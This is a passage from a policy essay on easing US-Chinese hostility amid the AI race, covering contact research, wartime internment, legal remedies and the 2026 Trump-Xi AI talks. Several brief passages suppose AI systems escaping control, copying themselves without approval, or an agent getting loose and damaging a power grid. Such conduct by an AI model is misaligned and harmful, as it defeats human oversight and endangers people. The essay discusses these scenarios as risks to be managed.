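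Matt Lowe's *Types of Contact* (2021) reports an experiment that more closely resembles a rivalry. Lowe randomly assigned young men in India to single-caste or mixed-caste cricket teams, and also varied the castes of their opponents. Men with teammates from other castes made more friends from other castes, while playing against other castes generally had the opposite effect. A Chinese doctoral student in an American laboratory is like a teammate, but most Americans encounter Chinese AI researchers only as opponents, in news stories about which country is ahead.

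Contact between groups still seems to help when people feel threatened. Van Assche and colleagues (2023) combined 34 studies covering almost 64,000 respondents and found that contact was associated with lower prejudice at least as strongly among people who saw the other group as a threat as among those who did not. These studies were correlational too.

The main difficulty is that exclusion removes the opportunity for contact. The number of Chinese students in the United States has fallen by more than a quarter from its peak. The number of American students in China fell from more than 11,000 in 2018–19 to under 1,000 by early 2024, largely because of the pandemic. In November 2023 Xi offered to host 50,000 young Americans over five years. That would help, though the students who accept may already be curious about China.

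Bad contact can also do harm. In *How Discrimination Increases Chinese Overseas Students' Support for Authoritarian Rule*, Fan, Pan and colleagues (2020) showed hostile comments to Chinese undergraduates in the United States. Racist comments about Chinese people made the students more supportive of authoritarian government, while non-racist criticism of the Chinese government did not.

### Correcting beliefs about what the other side thinks

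People often dehumanize a group because they believe it dehumanizes them. In *They See Us as Less Than Human* (2016), Kteily, Hodson and Bruneau found that Americans who learned that another group dehumanized them were more willing to dehumanize that group in return. If people overestimate how much a rival group dehumanizes them, telling them the truth should make them dehumanize it less.

The best evidence that rivals exaggerate each other's hostility comes from American politics. Moore-Berg and colleagues (2020) found that Democrats and Republicans thought the other party disliked and dehumanized them about twice as much as it really did. When Landry and colleagues told partisans how human the other party had actually rated them, the partisans rated that party as more human in turn. In a similar experiment by Mernyk and colleagues (2022), participants learned that few of their opponents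 supported political violence. The participants' own support for it fell and was still lower about a month later.

Correcting people's beliefs about the other side helps only when the truth is more favorable than what they believed. Most Americans and Chinese people have a low opinion of each other's country, so reporting those opinions accurately could increase hostility. Some more specific facts are more encouraging. For example, Americans view Chinese people favorably, and 60 percent of Chinese respondents in the 2025 survey by Zeller and colleagues did not want to answer American visa restrictions by restricting Americans. It is uncertain whether either fact would surprise people enough to change their minds. Most Americans and Chinese people also have little experience of each other to check a statistic against, whereas Republicans and Democrats usually know members of the other party.

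### Describing a person instead of a country

Li and Shi, in *Interpersonal Expression of Anti-Foreign Sentiment*, tested a simple way to make foreigners seem less abstract, using simultaneous surveys in the United States and China. In a control group that only rated the other country, about 65 percent of Chinese participants and 59 percent of American participants gave an unfavorable answer. Other participants learned that they had a partner in the other country who would see their answer. Some of them also read personal details about the partner, such as a liking for chocolate ice cream. Another group learned whether the partner viewed their own country positively or negatively.

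In both countries, people who knew they had a partner and people who had read the personal details rated the other country more favorably than the control group did. People also became friendlier when they heard that the partner liked their country, and much harsher when they heard that the partner disliked it.

Some of the warmth may have been politeness, since participants knew that a foreigner would read their answer. Li and Shi also don't say how many people took part or how long the effect lasted. But the result agrees with a study of American partisans. Voelkel and colleagues (2024) tested 25 short treatments on 32,059 people, and stories about likable individuals from the other party were among the best at reducing hostility. Personal details, such as a favorite ice cream, might be especially useful against the stereotype of Chinese engineers as machine-like, because they show that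 a person has individual tastes.

Friendlier feelings don't necessarily change what people want the government to do. In the partisan study, showing people likable members of the other party reduced hostility the most, while correcting false beliefs was among the most effective ways to reduce support for undemocratic practices. Many Republicans already seem to think well of Chinese people but still want fewer Chinese students in the United States.

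### Which Chinese signals reassure Americans?

China's government can also affect how threatened Americans feel. In December 2022 Lin and Ralston surveyed 1,270 American foreign policy experts and 1,931 members of the public about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of ports, railways and other projects abroad. Everyone read that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had said worries about the program in Africa were overstated. A control group read no more than that, while the other groups each read a different reason for his view. In one version he said China was forgiving and restructuring African debts, which costs it money. In another he said the program benefited everyone, including the United States if it chose to join. In a third he complained of hypocrisy, because the United States invests in Africa too.

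Participants also rated how much the program threatened American interests, from 0 to 6. The debt relief lowered the average rating among think tank researchers by 0.50 points. The promise of mutual benefit lowered it by about 0.53 among Republican experts, security specialists and East Asia specialists, who might otherwise disagree about China. The complaint about hypocrisy instead raised the rating by about 0.23 among both policymakers and the public.

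Nothing Wang said reassured the policymakers, who have the most power over visas and chips. Their ratings were also 0.82 to 1.07 points higher than those of the other groups. The other effects need to be replicated, because only about 60 of the 231 think tank researchers would have read each version, and with so many signals and subgroups, a few differences could appear by chance. The survey measured fear of a Chinese program, so it doesn't show whether the signals affected concern for Chinese people.

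If the findings apply to AI, Beijing would gain more from making a sacrifice than from complaining about unfair treatment. It could, for example, delay releasing a powerful open-weight model until foreign experts had tested it. Chinese officials often ask for fairness, and the White House accepted the word in its summary of the September 2026 summit, which promised a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Americans may object less to the word than to being accused of double standards.

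### What Bush's appeal achieved

Six days after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush visited a mosque in Washington and said that "Islam is peace". Three days later, he told Congress that America's enemy was not its "many Muslim friends". A leader can sway supporters by telling them what people like them believe. Such an appeal also gives lower-ranking officials a reason to hold back.

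According to the Pew Research Center's *Post September 11 Attitudes* (2001), the share of Americans with a favorable view of Muslim Americans rose from 45 percent in March 2001 to 59 percent in November. Among conservative Republicans, the people most likely to listen to Bush, it rose from 35 to 64 percent. This fits the idea that his words mattered, though Americans of all kinds felt unusually united that autumn. Anti-Muslim hate crimes also fell the next year, but this is weaker evidence because such attacks usually subside as the shock passes.

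Views of Islam itself soon worsened. Between March 2002 and July 2003, the share of Americans who thought Islam more likely than other religions to encourage violence rose from 25 to 44 percent. Bush had kept to his message, but others on his side contradicted it. The evangelist Franklin Graham, who had prayed at his inauguration, called Islam "a very evil and wicked religion". Despite his appeal, Bush's own administration began registering men from mostly Muslim countries in 2002.

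The wording of an appeal may matter too. In *Everybody Lies* (2017), Seth Stephens-Davidowitz describes Google searches during President Obama's speech after a 2015 terrorist attack in California. Hostile searches about Muslims rose while Obama was telling Americans they had a duty to reject discrimination. When he mentioned Muslim athletes and soldiers, people began searching for them instead. This is only one speech, and searches don't directly measure opinions, but the pattern fits the other evidence that describing people works better than lecturing about them.

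### Which legal checks worked in time?

Some protections worked within days, while others came long after most of the harm.

| Check | When it came | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to airlines after September 11 | 10 days after the attacks | Warned them not to single out passengers by ethnicity or religion |
| Objections in Parliament to British internment | About two months after mass arrests began in 1940 | Led the government to start releasing refugees |
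| Courts in the China Initiative's academic cases | One to five years after arrest | Cleared defendants one at a time |
| Supreme Court ruling on loyal Japanese American citizens | More than two years after the camps opened | Ended their detention |
| End of the registration program for men from mostly Muslim countries | Suspended after 9 years, abolished after 14 | Removed the rule |
| Redress for Japanese Americans | 46 years after the removal | Apologized and paid survivors |

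The fastest checks depended on particular people. Norman Mineta, Bush's transportation secretary, had lived in a wartime camp as a child, and his department sent the letter to airlines. He later recalled Bush telling the Cabinet, the day after the attacks, that what had happened to "Norm" in 1942 must not happen again. Some airlines still removed passengers who looked Middle Eastern, and several later settled with the government.

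Mineta's story is also the best evidence for what the 1988 redress law achieved. An official apology lets later critics quote the government's own words against it, and it makes repeating the wrong more embarrassing. Congress passed the law by 243 votes to 141 in the House and 69 to 27 in the Senate, during a bitter trade quarrel with Japan. The government eventually paid about 82,000 people. But many former prisoners had died by then, and the law covered only citizens and permanent residents. Japanese Latin Americans, whom the United States had brought to its camps from countries such as Peru, had to sue. In 1998 the government offered them $5,000 each, a quarter of what the others got.

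In 1971 Congress had already barred the government from imprisoning any citizen without an act of Congress, partly because Japanese Americans had campaigned against an old law that allowed detention camps in an emergency. The new law gave citizens only partial protection after the September 11 attacks. In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress's vote to use force after the attacks authorized the detention of a citizen whom allied forces had captured in Afghanistan, but that he had the right to challenge the evidence against him. The 1971 law does not protect foreigners.

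Requiring individual evidence is the most direct remedy for excluding people by category, because an official must explain what a particular person did. Such rules can fail under pressure. In the autumn of 1939, British tribunals began questioning about 73,000 Germans and Austrians individually, and left some 66,000 of them free. In the summer of 1940, as France fell, the government interned thousands of those the tribunals had left free. The tribunals' findings still made it easier to argue for releasing people once the panic eased.

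The end of the China Initiative is more encouraging, because it came while the rivalry was getting worse. It shows that a government can become more careful about Chinese people in the same year that it gets tougher on Chinese technology. The Justice Department dropped the program in February 2022, eight months before the chip controls. By then a judge had acquitted Anming Hu, prosecutors had dropped other weak cases, scientists had organized against the program, and a new administration was willing to listen. In August 2022, in the CHIPS and Science Act, Congress also told research agencies to protect their work from foreign interference without discriminating by race, ethnicity or national origin.

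Courts helped the professors because the government had to prove its case against each one. A visa applicant in Shanghai has no such protection, since American judges almost never review a consular officer's refusal. A rule giving applicants a written reason and a second review would help many of the people an AI race is likely to exclude. It would cost money, and it would probably need exceptions for secret evidence because it would sometimes force officials to reveal what they know.

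### Making loss of control the common enemy

Another approach is to change how officials describe AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to build AI far smarter than people creates three dangers. A country could lose the race, the race could start a war, or everyone could lose control of the technology. Losing control would be as bad for Americans as for Chinese people. An AI system can be dangerous without hating anyone if it pursues goals that use up what humans need.

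This gives each country a selfish reason to want the other to be competent. If a Chinese laboratory builds such a system first, Americans will be safer if its engineers know how to control it. Rendall and colleagues therefore think joint research on AI safety could succeed even if other attempts at cooperation fail. They add that a race hinders this research by encouraging secrecy and leaving less time for safety work. Officials who are afraid enough of losing might even accept a high risk of catastrophe. If there are several developers, the least cautious one could determine the outcome for everyone.

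Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a more modest case in *Beyond the AI Race*. When trust is low, people can mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. Xiao would let the competition continue but handle risks separately, starting with small steps such as comparing safety tests and agreeing on terminology.

Neither work tests whether this language changes how people feel about foreigners, and the other evidence is mixed. In *Drawing Attention to Global Climate Change Decreases Support for War* (2012), Pyszczynski and colleagues found that imagining the worldwide effects of climate change could make people favor peace over conflict, at least after they were reminded of their own mortality. But in GovAI's experiment on the AI arms race, Stephen Hawking's appeal to common humanity had little effect.

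COVID-19 is a discouraging precedent because the virus threatened everyone, yet the two governments spent much of the pandemic blaming each other. An AI disaster would also start in a particular country. If a system escaped from a company in Hangzhou, many Americans would probably see a Chinese attack or Chinese negligence before they saw a common danger. Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, so the shared danger may seem least real early on, when there is the most time to act.

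Critics also object that a threat to all of humanity can be used to justify almost anything, including force against people who won't cooperate. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data center that broke an international ban on advanced AI. He said the ban should not serve any one nation's interests, but enforcing it this way would still mean attacking a particular country. The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, warned in *The Concept of the Political* that a state that claims to fight for humanity can deny that its enemy is human.

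The objection is serious, but it isn't a reason to prefer the language of a race, which can justify the same airstrike with less regard for the people it would hit. It does suggest that appeals to common danger need to come with rules that both countries helped write and that bind them both. Otherwise, the country with the better models may treat its own interests as humanity's.

### Scientists' dialogues

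Scientists from rival countries can sometimes talk when their governments can't. From 1957 the Pugwash conferences brought American and Soviet scientists together to discuss nuclear weapons. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits such contacts with helping to persuade Soviet leaders to accept limits on missile defenses. The scientists had influence partly because some advised their governments.

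AI researchers have copied this approach. Since 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of computing's highest prize. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed non-binding "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping to build weapons of mass destruction.

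Less formal meetings also continue. *Bridging the divide* (Chik, 2026) describes a gathering of AI developers and entrepreneurs in Hong Kong in July 2026. One of them, Pak-Sun Ting of Votee AI, called such cooperation a "small undercurrent" against geopolitics, which is probably a fair estimate of its size. People work as teammates at meetings like these, but those who attend already want to cooperate, and travel limits on both sides keep some of the most important researchers away.

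### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments have also begun talking about AI. Trump and Xi discussed it in Beijing in May 2026, and Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks planned for September as the first AI dialogue between the two countries under the Trump administration. At their Washington summit that month, Trump and Xi set up the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. They also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

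Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both steps from the Chinese side. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) added that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises, but reported no major breakthroughs. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead.

An incident channel deals with the problem Xiao describes. If an American company's AI agent got loose and damaged a Chinese power grid, American officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered it. But the channel is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down the Chinese spy balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

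Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the trip, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Afterward, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

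The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. In it, Xi calls for cooperation on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but the article does not mention an agreement on military decisions. The two sides may have understood the conversation differently, or Beijing may have preferred not to publicize a promise. Either way, outsiders have no text to hold the governments to and no way to check whether a human is in charge of a weapon.

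The agreements are a modest gain for moral concern. A rule that requires a person to be involved before a major attack could save lives on both sides. But the AI agreements, as reported, contain nothing about students, researchers or visas, so they do little for the people the rivalry excludes.

### Would milder language weaken deterrence?

Hawks reasonably object that softer language might make voters complacent and lead Beijing to doubt American resolve. They argue that the United States needs weapons to deter China from attacking Taiwan or American computer networks, and that voters have to be willing to pay for them. In the 2023 experiment on the threat from China, a blunt warning raised support for military spending in both parties, which supports part of their argument.

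Deterrence, however, depends on what a government will do in response to particular actions. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat also needs an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will prevent the shot. A Chinese leader who thinks Americans are hostile whatever China does has less reason to hold back. Insults to Chinese people make that belief more likely and add nothing to the threat.

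Ronald Reagan softened his language about the Soviet Union during a large military buildup. In January 1984, he asked Americans to imagine a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple, Jim and Sally. He thought they would talk about their children and their jobs, not their governments. The buildup continued, and serious arms control followed within a few years. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power probably contributed more to arms control than the speech did. But nothing suggests that the speech made Moscow doubt American strength.

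The week of the Shenzhen summit is a more recent example. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two leaders holding hands and briefly hugging. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

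The form of restraint with the best evidence is blaming the "Chinese government" instead of "China". In the Committee of 100's experiment, people thought better of Chinese immigrants when an article about stolen technology used the first wording. That wording also makes the accusation more precise, and an official can use it while announcing new sanctions. It doesn't require vague language, which hawks are right to say can be a mistake. If officials avoided mentioning Chinese government hackers, the public would be less informed and Beijing might feel freer to continue.
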